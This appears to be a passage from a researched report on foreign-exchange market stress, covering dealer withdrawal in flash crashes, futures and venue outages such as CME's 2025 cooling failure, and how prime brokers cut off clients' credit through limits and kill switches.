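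For a few seconds between 09:31 and 09:32, nobody on EBS was offering to buy euros for francs at any price. In the 20 minutes to 09:50, trades in which a bank's program accepted a quoted price accounted for more than three quarters of the franc's rise.

The franc was worth more without the floor, and somebody had to trade it to its new level, so a large price move wasn't necessarily a fault. The researchers fitted a statistical model that relates price changes over five minutes to earlier price changes and to each group's orders. It counts lasting moves as new information reaching the "efficient" price and moves that soon reverse as noise. On this measure, the banks' programs mostly generated noise. People contributed most of the information, while the share from trading firms and hedge funds fell from almost a third to nearly nothing. These estimates deserve less weight than the counts of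 who posted prices, because the nine hours of trading studied on 15 January contain only 108 five-minute periods and the researchers left out a few of the most extreme price changes.

Prices also became inconsistent. A trader can turn euros into francs directly or go through dollars, and should get almost the same rate either way. Before the shock, a gap of more than one basis point appeared in 0.004% of the tenth-of-a-second intervals. On 15 January it appeared in 0.9% of them, and the average profit available rose from about 10 basis points to 181. Programs had previously traded on such gaps, which helps to close them. That day, no group traded more when gaps appeared, according to a summary by Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) for the Bank of England's staff blog.

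The shock barely disturbed trading in the euro against the dollar. Banks' programs also supplied less liquidity there that day, but trading firms and hedge funds made up for it.

### The central bank among the human traders

The SNB was probably one of the "people" in these figures, since it tends to trade by hand. If it had done most of the buying, the steadiness of human traders in the data would be weak evidence about the others. EBS's data are anonymous, so Breedon and colleagues estimated which trades were the SNB's, using earlier research showing that its orders cluster at round prices and come in bursts. When they removed the suspected trades, people still posted prices far more often than they accepted them, by 30.4 percentage points instead of 33.5. But the drop in the banks' net figure was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

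Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude in the journal version of *Judgment day* that the SNB first stepped aside and then steadied the market more by signalling than by trading. A central bank that visibly buys at a certain price shows other traders roughly where it wants the fall to end, so they can buy near that price with less fear of a further drop. The researchers suggest that people read such signals better than programs did, which may explain why human traders mattered so much. If they are right, the most effective brake that morning was a signal that no dealer could have sent, because it came from an institution with an unlimited supply of francs.

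### Why the programs left

Breedon and colleagues could tell from the EBS labels what each group did, but not why. A bank's program may have stopped because it reached a limit written into its code, or because a manager switched it off. The bank may also have had stricter capital or trading rules for programs than for staff. Some of the apparent shift from computers to people could even have happened within a single bank, if it turned off its program and its traders began entering orders by hand.

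The "bank program" label also covers very different activities. EBS estimated that about 30% of this trading came from systems that collect and carry out clients' orders. Those clients may have included brokers forced to close customers' positions. In a 2019 version of *Judgment Day*, Breedon, Chen and colleagues found that programs trading for clients did more harm than programs high-frequency firms use to trade their own money. They also suspected that some of the banks' franc buying was automatic hedging of options. Both explanations are consistent with forced orders continuing to arrive after firms had stopped quoting prices, but neither is proven.

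One morning is also too little evidence that people are generally steadier than programs. Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, said in the speech *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders withdrew from sterling in October 2016. Breedon and colleagues draw the more modest lesson that a market benefits from traders who do not all react the same way.

### The yen in January 2019

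The yen crash of 3 January 2019 began more slowly. Apple had cut its revenue forecast, and for about an hour the yen rose gently while spreads hardly changed. New York had closed, Tokyo had not opened, and Japanese banks were on holiday. Conditions worsened shortly after 9:30 am Sydney time. At 9:36 the yen jumped 3% against the dollar in about 30 seconds, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, and the spread widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. The Australian dollar then fell 3% against the US dollar in about two minutes.

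Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, timed the dollar's slide against the yen at six minutes and sterling's 2016 fall at 15 seconds. The six minutes presumably include the decline before the sudden jump. The disorder that followed lasted three minutes in the yen and 30 seconds in sterling, so the slower slide did not bring a quicker recovery, and extra time to react is of little use if few dealers are at work.

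The forced orders came largely from Japanese private investors. Many had made a carry trade, borrowing yen cheaply to hold currencies that pay more interest. When the yen rises, these positions lose money, and retail brokers automatically close them once the loss reaches a set level. Closing them means buying yen, which pushes the yen up further. *Anatomy of Sudden Yen Appreciations* (Han and Westelius, 2019) identifies the carry trade as an important amplifier of rapid rises in the yen generally. Yen volumes that morning were 29 times their normal level, according to CLS figures reported by FX Markets (2019), but liquidity was poor and a great many people were trading at terrible prices.

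As in the franc, buyers using their own judgement seem to have helped end the fall. Traders told the Reserve Bank of Australia that banks and large investors bought Australian dollars near the low. The steadier price may then have allowed quoting programs to switch back on. Both currencies recovered about half of their moves within minutes, and spreads were normal within an hour. The Reserve Bank cautions that it cannot firmly conclude from the data what restored order.

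Sometimes only a few dealers stop quoting. Sterling dropped from just under $1.08 to $1.0327 on a Monday morning in September 2022. *Did Sterling Flash Crash on Monday?* (Lambert, 2022) quotes a client who said that "one or two" of its dealers had stopped supplying prices. Individual spreads widened from 0.1 cents to about 0.5 cents. Trading was thin, but Singapore and Tokyo were open, and most of that client's dealers kept quoting.

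### Why dealers stayed in April 2025

Dealers were steadier still when US tariff announcements shook the market in April 2025. *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* reports that a trade of a given size moved prices much less than in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Trading on the inter-dealer platforms rose only modestly.

The most likely reason is that dealers had clients on both sides. They matched most of these trades internally, so their positions were small and so were their losses. In the ten-dealer example, if other clients had wanted to buy 160 million of the 200 million on sale, the dealers would have absorbed only 40 million. The price would have fallen 0.04% and nobody would have reached a limit. On 15 January 2015, dealers could match much less because so many clients wanted francs at once. Dealers in 2025 could also pass risk to other parts of their own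 banking groups, and spot trades within those groups had more than doubled since 2022.

The April figures are good evidence that dealers did not withdraw for days, but weaker evidence that they did not withdraw for minutes. The comparisons are of typical conditions across whole months and price changes across whole days, so a withdrawal as short as the one in the yen would barely have affected them.

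## When one venue stops and the others trade on

When a dealer stops quoting, its prices disappear from every venue it uses, but when a venue stops, most of its customers can send their orders elsewhere. How much a partial halt slows the market depends on how many orders move and whether dealers elsewhere relied on the closed venue for their prices.

### An illustration of what happens to the orders

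The figures here are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose a venue has a share *s* of a market's liquidity and handles the same share of its orders. It halts, and a fraction *d* of its orders goes to other venues while the rest wait. Those venues normally handle 1 − s of all orders. They now handle (1 − s) + d·s, with no extra liquidity. If the price moves in proportion to the orders pressing on that liquidity, price impact on the remaining venues is multiplied by:

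1 + d·s/(1 − s)

When s is 30% and every order moves, the factor is 1.43, so a burst of selling that would have lowered the price by 1% lowers it by 1.43%. If only half the orders move, the factor is 1.21. The halt removes s·(1 − d) of the orders from the market, which is nothing in the first case and 15% in the second. In this example, closing a venue whose customers all go elsewhere stops no trading and makes prices less stable for everyone.

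Dealers on the other venues may also become more cautious. If they cut their liquidity to a fraction *c* of its usual level, price impact is multiplied again by 1/*c*. When a venue with 2% of the market stops, moving all its orders raises price impact elsewhere by about 2%. But if dealers took their reference price from that venue and cut their liquidity to a quarter without it, price impact rises to about four times its usual level. A venue would need roughly three quarters of the market to have the same effect through diverted orders alone. If dealers cut their liquidity by only 29%, losing the 2% venue raises price impact as much as diverted orders alone do when the 30% venue stops.

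The formula probably overstates the effect on a calm day. Firms that quoted on the closed venue can often quote elsewhere, and if their quotes moved there as readily as their customers' orders, price impact would not change. Some of the diverted orders would also be buy orders that could match the diverted sell orders. Neither effect can be relied on in a crash, because most orders are on one side and the firms that quote prices are already leaving.

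### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, after New York had closed and before Tokyo opened, the pound was trading at about $1.26. It then fell by nearly 10% in about 40 seconds and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

Partway through the fall, CME's futures exchange paused trading in sterling futures for ten seconds. The pause came from an automatic safeguard called velocity logic, which stops the exchange from matching orders for a few seconds if a contract's price moves more than a set amount within a few moments. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during that time. The pause is meant to interrupt a faulty program or a chain of automatic orders, and to give buyers time to arrive. The spot market had no comparable pause.

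Bank Underground describes what happened to orders on the Thomson Reuters platform, now LSEG Matching, which handled between 5% and 10% of spot trading in sterling against the dollar. Its account and the time of the futures pause fit together as follows:

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:06 to 00:07 | About £60 million of orders to buy and sell sat at the ten price levels nearest the market |
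| 00:07:00 | Orders to sell sterling began to exceed orders to buy, and the price fell 1.8% in 15 seconds |
| 00:07:15 | Velocity logic paused sterling futures on CME for ten seconds |
| 00:07:17 | Almost no orders to buy sterling remained on the spot platform |
| About 00:07:45 | The order book recovered for a time, then thinned badly again |
| Shortly after 00:09 | Orders to buy dropped sharply once more |
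| 00:09:30 | The order book began to refill |

The Bank of England's researchers also estimated how far the price should have fallen given the orders they could see. Their model of how much an imbalance between buying and selling usually moves sterling allows for traders splitting a large order into many small ones. It gave a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on its settings. The 1.8% fall before the pause is well within that range, but the full fall of nearly 10% is more than three times the top of it.

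*The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), the working paper behind the estimate, says that this excess "might support" the suggestion that the futures pause amplified the crash. The mechanism is the one in the 2% example. Futures had a small share of trading, so diverted orders would have mattered little, but some spot dealers calculated their quotes from futures prices and may have stopped quoting without them. If the orders themselves justified a fall of 1% to 3%, liquidity would have to drop to between a tenth and three tenths of normal to produce a fall of 10%. An order book with almost no buyers is consistent with a drop of that size or larger.

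### Why the pause's role is unproven

The falling price triggered the pause, so the pause's own effect is hard to isolate. Whatever was driving sterling down at 00:07:15, including stop-loss orders and option hedging, was still doing so two seconds later and might have emptied the order book even if futures had stayed open. Dealers' programs may also have reached their own volatility limits at almost the same moment as CME's safeguard, because a fast price fall triggers both.

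The pause cannot have started the crash. Sinclair found that the decline began on several venues within microseconds, and that trading was very orderly for the first 15 seconds, with time for thousands of trades. Anyone following the prices could have seen the move and reacted. The pause could still have turned an ordinary fall into an extraordinary one.

Buyers vanished just after futures stopped, which gives this claim some support. But the pause lasted ten seconds, and the order book took about two and a half minutes to start refilling. The pause could still have had a lasting effect if firms had to restart their quoting programs by hand, or if they distrusted futures prices after trading resumed. Checking this would require the firms' own records, because a platform's order book shows that a dealer's orders disappeared but not why.

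The model's estimate also does not separate the effects of the futures pause, the hour of the night and dealers' loss limits. It shows that the fall was too large for the visible orders under normal conditions, so liquidity must have been far below normal or other orders must have contributed. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) concluded that several factors combined, and gave particular weight to the time of day and to automatic selling such as option hedging. The Independent reported that the BIS found no hard evidence of a "fat finger" typing error but could not rule one out.

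### Who was still trading

The UK regulator's data come from a different part of the market. Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018), in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, used about 30,000 reports of over-the-counter derivatives trades, nearly all of them forwards. They defined the crash as a 21-minute period that includes much of the recovery.

Dealers' trading in sterling forwards and similar contracts against the dollar fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, less than 1% of normal. The £32 million may be an average over only those seconds in which a trade took place, since £32 million every second would come to about £2.8 trillion a day, more than half the value of all currency trading in the world. It also covers the whole day, including London's busiest hours, so part of the drop reflects the time of night. Even allowing generously for both, dealers were trading very little.

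Trading costs rose to about 60 times their usual level. The researchers' explanation centres on the fall in trades between dealers, from 61% of the market to 2%. With hardly anyone else to pass sterling on to, dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades, so each new client trade left them holding more of a falling currency. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms took part in 98% of the remaining trades, compared with 35% normally. About 55% of their trades were with non-financial companies, which were mostly selling sterling. The financial firms bought at poor prices and in amounts too small to stop the fall.

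Forward trading stayed open on 7 October but deteriorated, because dealers use the spot price to value forwards. As spot trading thinned, spot prices became less informative, so forward dealers quoted more cautiously. Spot dealers then had more trouble hedging with forwards, which thinned spot trading further. The FCA estimates that this loop made spot liquidity 12% worse than it would otherwise have been. CME futures could have affected the spot market in the same way, but the 12% estimate does not measure their effect.

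### The dispute over the low

Because the venues kept trading at different prices, participants had to decide afterwards how far sterling had fallen. According to IBTimes UK's *Pound hit by 'flash crash' in Asia before limping back up*, Thomson Reuters cancelled a trade at $1.1378 and raised its reported low to $1.1491. It also published a second figure of $1.1500, the lowest price at which at least £5 million had traded within three minutes (Golovtchenko, 2016, *Thomson Reuters Officially Confirms GBP/USD Lowest Spot Rate*). Some retail brokers showed lows under $1.10, while others' prices never fell below $1.20.

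Risk.net's *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* reports that a group of banks agreed on their own figure for the low, more than 4% above some traded rates, the lowest of which was around $1.13. That would put the banks' figure at roughly $1.18 or higher. The difference could decide whether a contract paid out. Some options expire worthless if the currency touches a set level, so an option with its level at $1.16 would have survived on the banks' figure and expired on Thomson Reuters' figure.

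Accounts of the crash also differ partly because they use different lows. The fall from $1.26 was 8.8% if measured to $1.1491, and 9.7% if measured to the cancelled trade at $1.1378.

### The CME outage of 28 November 2025

Nine years later, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago provided a much better test of what happens when futures prices disappear. At 02:40 London time on Friday 28 November 2025, it stopped all of CME's markets, including the currency futures and EBS, the inter-dealer platform CME owns. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025) called it one of the exchange's longest outages in years.

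This outage is useful evidence about halts because it cut dealers off from the same prices as a deliberate closure by CME would have. The cooling failure had nothing to do with exchange rates, so any sudden change in trading costs at 02:40 in 2025 was probably due to the outage. In 2016, by contrast, the falling pound caused the pause, so nobody could separate their effects.

The venues reopened in stages. The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX's case, BofA says* lists the times from CME's notices. EBS's main market reopened at 12:00 London time, after more than nine hours. Futures followed at 13:30, and two further currency services, EBS Direct and FX Spot Plus, reopened at 14:30. CME cancelled many of the orders waiting when its systems failed, so those orders did not trade at prices chosen the night before.

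Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026) found in *How resilient are decentralised markets?*, a study for the Swiss National Bank, that clients could still trade on other platforms and directly with banks. But trading became considerably more expensive, which the researchers attribute mainly to the missing futures prices.

They reached that conclusion by comparing currency pairs that the outage affected differently. Some pairs trade mainly on EBS, which was closed, and others on LSEG Matching, which stayed open. Some have an actively traded CME future and others do not. A pair could therefore lose its main spot platform, its futures price, both or neither. The trade press reported these results:

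| Currency pairs | What the outage closed | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on LSEG Matching, no corresponding CME future | Neither their main spot platform nor a future | None |
| Mainly on LSEG Matching, with a CME future | The future | More than doubled |
| Euro against the dollar: mainly on EBS, with a CME future | Both | About eight times as wide |

The first two rows come from a column by the journalist Colin Lambert in *The Last Look…* (Lambert, 2026), and the third from Risk.net's *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB*. The first two are the clearest evidence that futures matter. Both groups kept their main spot platform, so the difference between them is probably due to the futures. A general rise in caution that morning would have widened spreads in the first group too.

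The third row is harder to interpret. The euro lost EBS as well as its futures, and its spread widened much more than the spreads of pairs that lost only futures. Losing EBS may have done considerable harm, or the result may be peculiar to the euro, whose spread against the dollar is normally so small that a slight increase is a large multiple of it. According to the Swiss FX Committee's *Minutes* (2026), Frei told a group of banks and investors in May 2026 that futures were more important for finding the right price than the main spot platforms. The three rows are better evidence that futures are important than that they are more important than those platforms.

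The order of reopening points the other way. EBS reopened at 12:00, 90 minutes before futures. If spreads were wide because dealers lacked the futures price, they should have stayed wide until 13:30. But at 12:58, Fleetham (2025), in *Bid-Ask Spreads on Currencies Narrow as EBS Trade Resumes*, reported that spreads had already narrowed. Dealers were buying euros at $1.1569 and selling them at $1.1570. This is a single newswire report, and its prices are rounded to a hundredth of a cent, too coarse to show whether spreads were fully back to normal. Dealers had also had nine hours to find substitutes for the futures price, and London trading is busier at midday than in the middle of the night. Even so, the report suggests that a public spot price can replace much of what the futures price provides.

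### Banks and trading firms

The outage affected banks much less than principal trading firms. According to Lambert's account of the study, banks relied on matching their own clients' orders and traded normally. A bank with thousands of clients can judge the price of a euro partly from what those clients are buying and selling. A trading firm has few or no clients and depends on prices from public venues.

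Risk.net put the widening for principal trading firms at nearly 30 times. An earlier Risk.net article, *CME outage sparks FX soul search*, gave an increase of two to four times for pairs with active futures, and of up to 124 times for some non-bank firms. The 30 times figure seems to be for the group, and the 124 times figure for the worst case. At least one non-bank withdrew its prices altogether, according to FX Markets' *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. Firms that quote non-deliverable forwards, which settle in dollars because the other currency is hard to move abroad, had trouble because they needed interest rates from CME's interest-rate futures, which were also down.

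*CME outage sparks FX soul search* puts currency futures at about 2% of the volume in spot and forward trading, so diverted orders alone would have raised price impact by about 2%. If spreads widen in proportion as liquidity falls, a two- to fourfold increase implies that dealers cut liquidity to between a half and a quarter of its usual level. The 2% share understates how much of the market closed that morning, because EBS was down too. But pairs traded mainly on LSEG Matching lost little besides the futures price, and their spreads still more than doubled.

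### Whether clients were harmed

Days after the outage, Lambert (2025) argued in *The Last Look…* that it had little effect and was a problem of data rather than liquidity. Dealers told him that they quickly switched to other price sources after some initial disruption. The business that would have gone to EBS and CME probably spread across three or four other platforms. In his view, the firms that struggled were mostly "recyclers", which quote prices copied from public venues and have little capacity to take on risk themselves.

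After the Swiss study appeared, he discussed its use of spreads. The best price on a public platform usually applies to a trade of about 1 million units of currency, and much of the competition at that size is among trading firms. An asset manager wants a price for trading 5 million or more at once, and gets it from banks. He argued that companies make little use of either futures or EBS. Hedge funds and asset managers are connected to many venues and move to another when one closes.

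The sums also support his argument. Suppose the normal spread between the euro and the dollar is $0.00002. A company buying €1 million pays half of that above the midpoint, or $10. If the spread becomes eight times as wide, the company pays $80 on a purchase worth well over a million dollars. It probably would not notice the extra $70, though a trading firm that makes thousands of such trades a day would care.

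Lambert's evidence, however, is mostly what dealers told him, and dealers have a reason to say their clients were well served. He reported that some firms serving retail customers stopped trading, so some clients were affected. His claim that the market could not have functioned if it depended on futures is too strong. The Swiss researchers found a milder dependence, in which people could trade throughout but paid more.

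The timing of the outage may have made the market look more resilient than it is. The outage came the day after Thanksgiving, when many American traders were away. Fortune (2025) reported that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that morning that it "hasn't really been noticed". EBS was also back before 16:00 in London, when many funds trade at a daily benchmark rate. Banks would have needed outside prices and buyers much more on a morning like the one of the franc shock, when they could match few of their clients' orders.

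Lambert thinks the greater danger lies in the systems that process trades after they are made. If the settlement institution CLS, or Harmony, a network that connects prime brokers, had failed instead, firms would have had fewer alternatives. A trader who thought of EBS as a substitute for CME futures discovered that both depended on the same cooling system. EBS had once run from London, and Lambert notes that a good part of CME's currency business might have continued if it still did.

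### When Eurex stopped, bond dealers left

Government bonds in the euro area trade much as currencies do, through dealers and many platforms, but their futures trade on one exchange, Eurex. Faulty software stopped Eurex for several hours on 14 April 2020 and again on 1 July. *Outages in sovereign bond markets*, a European Central Bank working paper by Kerssenfischer and Helmus, compares bond trading during the outages with trading just before and after, and with similar days a week earlier and later. It uses data that identify the parties to each trade.

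The bonds could still be traded, since Eurex has no authority over that market. Yet trading fell sharply in German, French, Italian and Spanish bonds. On MTS, a platform where dealers trade with each other, firm quotes for German bonds disappeared almost completely, and very few remained for French and Spanish bonds. Italian bonds were affected least, probably because more of their trading takes place on MTS, but even their amount on offer fell by more than half. The data companies Bloomberg, Refinitiv and TP ICAP, which publish estimated bond prices, continued to show old ones.

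The trades that did take place were often at strange prices. Yields on bonds from the same government normally lie close to a smooth curve running from short to long maturities. During the outages, German yields strayed at least as far from the curve as they had at the peak of the pandemic turmoil in March 2020. They returned to it soon after Eurex reopened.

Most of the bad prices, including the worst, came from trades that clients made directly with each other, especially small trades. When dealers traded, they did so close to the fair price, so they evidently knew what bonds were worth without futures. But they had lost a way to protect themselves. A dealer who buys a German bond from a pension fund normally sells futures at once, so that a fall in bond prices costs it little. Without futures it would have to bear the risk, so most dealers stayed away and clients traded with each other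 instead.

A futures market gives dealers both a price and a hedge. When it stops, a dealer can sometimes get a price elsewhere, but replacing the hedge requires another market with enough buyers and sellers. Currency dealers in 2025 had several alternatives, including other spot platforms and their own clients. Bond dealers had few, because hundreds of different bonds are outstanding and most trade rarely.

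The size of the futures market is a poor guide to how much an outage disrupts bond trading. German bond futures trade about ten times as much as the bonds, so their importance is unsurprising. Spanish bond futures trade only about 1% as much as Spanish bonds, yet quotes for those bonds almost vanished too. Dealers in Spanish bonds probably use German or Italian futures for pricing and hedging, and the outage also halted trading in those.

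Outages in cash bond trading, by contrast, had little effect on futures. MTS opened about two and a half hours late on 12 January 2010, with almost no effect on futures. Bloomberg's terminals failed around the world for about two hours on 17 April 2015, and futures trading fell but hardly changed in cost. BrokerTec, the main electronic platform for US government bonds, went down for about two hours in January 2019, and US bond futures remained nearly as liquid as before. An outage at Eurex or its American counterpart also had little effect on the other exchange, even though European bond prices react strongly to American ones.

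A body can therefore stop far more trading than it has authority over. If Eurex closed its futures market, much of the trading in bonds would stop too, without Eurex ordering any bond dealer to do so. Closing a platform where the bonds themselves trade could change very little. But Eurex would have no control over which traders stopped. In 2020 the dealers who knew the fair price stopped first, and clients who had to trade were left to deal with each other.

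### Partial halts in share markets

A pause seemed to work in the American share markets on 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes in the first episode that people called a flash crash. An earlier version of CME's safeguard stopped trading in the main share-index future, the E-mini S&P 500, for five seconds. Its price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes on exchanges that the pause did not cover, and some traded for as little as a cent.

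The contrast with sterling may be due to the time of day. The 2010 pause came in the middle of the New York afternoon, when plenty of people were available to buy, while the sterling pause came when few dealers were at their desks. The contrast may also be due to luck, since nobody knows whether the index future would have turned upward at that moment without a pause. In both cases, the fall itself triggered the pause.

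Two studies of that day, both reviewed by Schroeder and colleagues, show how much a share market depends on the links between venues. Madhavan (2012) found that the crash hit shares harder if several exchanges had been competing to quote them beforehand. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that arbitrage between markets, in which traders buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, weakened in the minutes before the crash and then broke down. While arbitrage works, a buyer on one exchange also supports the price on the others. Once it fails, a seller shut out of one exchange may find hardly any buyers on another. Neither study isolates the effect of one exchange closing, so they support the diversion argument only indirectly.

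British evidence on who keeps trading is more encouraging. The FCA's study of circuit breakers in UK shares found that high-frequency trading firms, as a group, bought while prices were falling, and that large investment banks did much of the selling. A second FCA study, of smaller crashes in the shares of large and medium-sized British companies, found that the high-frequency firms bought at first but then joined the selling. Both groups still posted some orders throughout, so a trader who could not use one exchange would probably have found a price on another. Those crashes were much milder than the one in sterling, when dealers almost stopped trading forwards and other derivatives.

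## Cutting off a trader's credit

If a bank withdraws the credit a hedge fund trades on, the fund loses every venue and dealer where it was using the bank's name, whereas customers of a venue that closes can trade somewhere else. No other control in ordinary use reaches one trader in so many places. It also covers a good part of the market. GFXD's *FX Prime Brokerage* (2026), a paper from the Global FX Division, a trade body for 25 large currency dealers and other market participants, reports that clients traded $2.2 trillion a day through prime brokers in April 2025, or 23% of all currency trading. In spot trading alone, the share was 43%.

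### How a client trades in a bank's name

The arrangement rests on two contracts, which the Foreign Exchange Committee, a New York industry group, describes in *Foreign Exchange Prime Brokerage* (2005). In one, the prime broker promises its client that it will take over any trade that meets certain conditions. In the other, called a give-up agreement, it makes the same promise to a dealer. It also sends the dealer a notice for each client, stating what the client may trade, how far ahead the trades may settle and how large their total may be.

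Suppose a fund wants to buy 10 million euros. It agrees a price with a dealer, and both send the details to the prime broker. The prime broker checks that the two versions match and that the trade is within the limits. If so, it buys the euros from the dealer and sells them to the fund on the same terms. The dealer now has a trade with a large bank instead of a small fund, and the fund settles with one bank instead of dozens. On electronic platforms the dealer usually sees only the prime broker's name. The prime broker earns a fee on the volume and takes the loss if the fund cannot pay.

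The prime broker can refuse a trade on only four grounds: the client may not trade that product, the trade settles too far in the future, it exceeds the credit limit, or the details do not match. Otherwise the contract requires it to accept, so it cannot wait to see how the price moves before deciding. To stop a client, it has to withdraw permission for future trades. It has this power because it is a legal party to each trade, and many AI agents have no one in that role.

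### How quickly a cut-off takes effect

A prime broker can usually act against a client at once. Law Insider's *FX and Bullion Prime Brokerage Agreement*, a UBS contract, lets the bank change the client's dealing lines at any time without notice, and a client who objects can only leave.

Dealers have more protection. Under the Foreign Exchange Committee's *Master FX Give-Up Agreement* (2005), a standard contract, a cancellation or a lower limit takes effect one hour after the dealer receives notice. If the dealer is closed, the hour starts when it opens. Until the hour ends, the prime broker must still accept trades within the old limit. Some banks have agreed to faster terms. Law Insider's *FX Prime Brokerage Reverse Give-Up Agreement* (2012), a contract between UBS, another bank and a currency fund's manager, let any of them end the arrangement immediately, even by telephone.

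An hour is much too long in a market that can crash in 40 seconds. Electronic "kill switches" avoid the delay by blocking the client's orders at the venue, so the bank has no trade to accept. In 2011 the technology firm Traiana introduced a service, Harmony CreditLink, with four prime brokers and six trading platforms. Its chief executive said in Euromoney's *Traiana partners with FX banks and ECNs in new system* that a bank could now stop a client on all the platforms in less than a second, compared with 15 to 30 minutes before, though this is the vendor's own claim. DerivSource reported that the service later also covered dealers' own platforms. The service cannot block a trade that a client agrees by telephone, so the notice period in the contract still matters for those trades.

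Neither method cancels trades the client has already made. If a fund bought 80 million euros a minute before the cut-off, the prime broker must still pay the dealer, and the fund must still pay the prime broker. The position stops growing, but the prime broker can still lose money on it.

When the prime broker rightly refuses a trade, the dealer can lose money. Suppose the dealer sold the fund 20 million euros and bought the same amount elsewhere to cover the sale. Without the fund's trade, it is left holding the euros, and if the euro has fallen by half a cent, the dealer has lost $100,000. The Foreign Exchange Committee's *Compensation Agreement* (2005) lets the dealer recover such losses from the client, but it is a separate contract, and a dealer that has not signed one may have to bear the loss.

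### One limit on five venues

A client may use one bank's credit on several venues at once, so the bank has to decide how much to allow on each. Suppose the bank allows a client a net position of up to $100 million, and the client trades on five venues.

| How the bank sets the limit | Largest total position | Largest position on one venue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full limit on every venue | $500 million | $100 million | The bank may take five times the risk it intended |
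| Equal split | $100 million | $20 million | Credit runs out on one venue while the rest goes unused |
| One shared limit, updated in real time | $100 million | $100 million | All five venues depend on one system |

With a split limit, a client who wants to buy $60 million of euros on the venue with the best price can buy only $20 million there. The limit can also block a client with no net position. A client who has bought $20 million of euros on one venue and sold $20 million on another cannot buy more on the first or sell more on the second. A shared limit would allow the $60 million purchase, leave $40 million for the other venues, and offset purchases against sales.

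GFXD's *Promoting Greater Adoption of Dynamic, Real-time Credit Solutions in the FX Market* (2023) gives similar examples. In one, a prime broker willing to risk 100 units grants limits that add up to 600. In another, a bank splits 100 units equally among four channels, then turns away 55 units of business when most trading happens on one of them. According to the paper, prime brokers still relied mainly on such fixed limits.

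The choice also determines how much a faulty program can buy. If it buys $1 million a second on each of the five venues, full limits let it reach $500 million after 100 seconds, while a shared limit stops it at $100 million after 20 seconds. Someone who noticed the fault after ten seconds and had a kill switch that worked within one more second could stop it at $55 million. Someone who needed 15 minutes would act after the program had already reached either limit. The limit is therefore more dependable than a kill switch, because it works without anyone noticing the fault.

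The system has to update a shared limit as quickly as the client sends orders. If $40 million of credit is left and the client sends a $40 million order to each of two venues at the same instant, both may go through unless the system reserves the credit before each trade. If the system fails, the venues can either stop the client everywhere or keep using the last limits they received, which may let the client use the same credit several times.

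### What depends on Harmony and CLS

Many prime brokers rely on the same network, Traiana's Harmony, for this work. It passes trade details among clients, dealers and prime brokers. Traiana became part of OSTTRA in 2021. OSTTRA's network processed more than 350 million prime-brokerage transactions in 2025, according to *Keith Tippell* (2026), an e-Forex interview with the company's head of currency services. OSTTRA's *Credit Management* service also monitors limits, moves them between venues and runs kill switches.

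If Harmony failed, clients and dealers could still agree trades, but prime brokers would be slow to learn of them and would not know how much each client owed. Cautious banks would probably want to stop their clients from trading, but they might also have lost the kill switch. The standard give-up contract allows dealers to report trades by telephone if the usual system is down, but 350 million transactions a year is about 1.3 million every trading day, far too many to report this way. Banks trading on their own credit would be less affected.

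CLS, the settlement institution, is involved later, when the parties pay each other. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the first detailed BIS figures under a new method of classifying these payments. On an average day in April 2025, firms settled $14.2 trillion of obligations. They settled 36% of this, or $5.2 trillion, through payment-versus-payment systems, in which one payment goes through only if the other does. CLS runs the largest of these systems. The $5.2 trillion is less than the $8 trillion that CLS settles, presumably because CLS and the BIS count payments differently. Another 35% stayed within banking groups, and 15% went through netting, in which two firms offset what they owe each other and pay only the difference. For 3%, the dealer controlled the timing of payment. The last 10%, more than $1.4 trillion, had no protection, so a firm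 could pay in full and receive nothing.

Separate dealers settled 72% of their trades with each other through payment-versus-payment systems, so a CLS failure would affect them most. Suppose one dealer owes another 10 million euros and is due $11 million in return. If CLS stops before settlement, each dealer keeps its money but still owes it to the other, and the first may have to borrow the dollars it expected to receive that day. If the second dealer then goes bankrupt, the first must buy its dollars elsewhere. If the $11 million now costs 10.5 million euros, the first dealer loses half a million euros, not the full 10 million. The dealers could pay each other through ordinary banks instead, but whoever paid first would risk the whole amount, as Herstatt's trading partners did in 1974.

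Lambert considers Harmony and CLS a greater concentration risk than any single prime broker, and wants the industry to support alternatives to both, or at least separate backups. OSTTRA plans to start its own payment-versus-payment service in the first half of 2027 for currencies that CLS does not cover, such as the renminbi and the Polish zloty. The service would make those payments safer, but it will take its trade data from OSTTRA's existing platforms, so one failure there could disrupt settlement as well as credit checks.

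### Ways around a cut-off

More than three quarters of currency trading does not go through a prime broker. A large bank trades on its own credit, and each of its trading partners sets a separate limit for it. To stop such a bank by cutting off its credit, all of its partners would have to act.

Most clients who use prime brokers now have two, according to Lambert. A fund with a $100 million limit at each would lose only half its credit if one bank cut it off. The other bank might not know why, or even that it had happened. The Foreign Exchange Committee advises prime brokers to assume that clients want their trades kept confidential, even from the bank's own traders, except after a default. A fund with enough capital may also persuade dealers to trade with it directly.

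If a bank blocks all of a fund's orders while the price is moving against the fund, the fund cannot sell to limit its losses, as FXCM's clients found during the franc shock. It is often better to reduce the fund's limit on open positions. Under the standard give-up contract, the prime broker need not accept a trade that takes the client over its limit, or further over it. A fund with an $80 million position at a dealer could therefore still reduce it there after the bank had cut the limit to $20 million, as long as the trade met the other conditions, including a separate limit on each day's payments.

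The prime broker also decides whether to cut off a client mainly according to its own risk. A well-funded client that is disrupting the market may pose little danger to the bank, and it pays fees. The Foreign Exchange Committee recommends that prime brokers be ready to investigate dealers' complaints of unethical trading and consider dropping the client, but it does not require this.

### Who lost access after 2015

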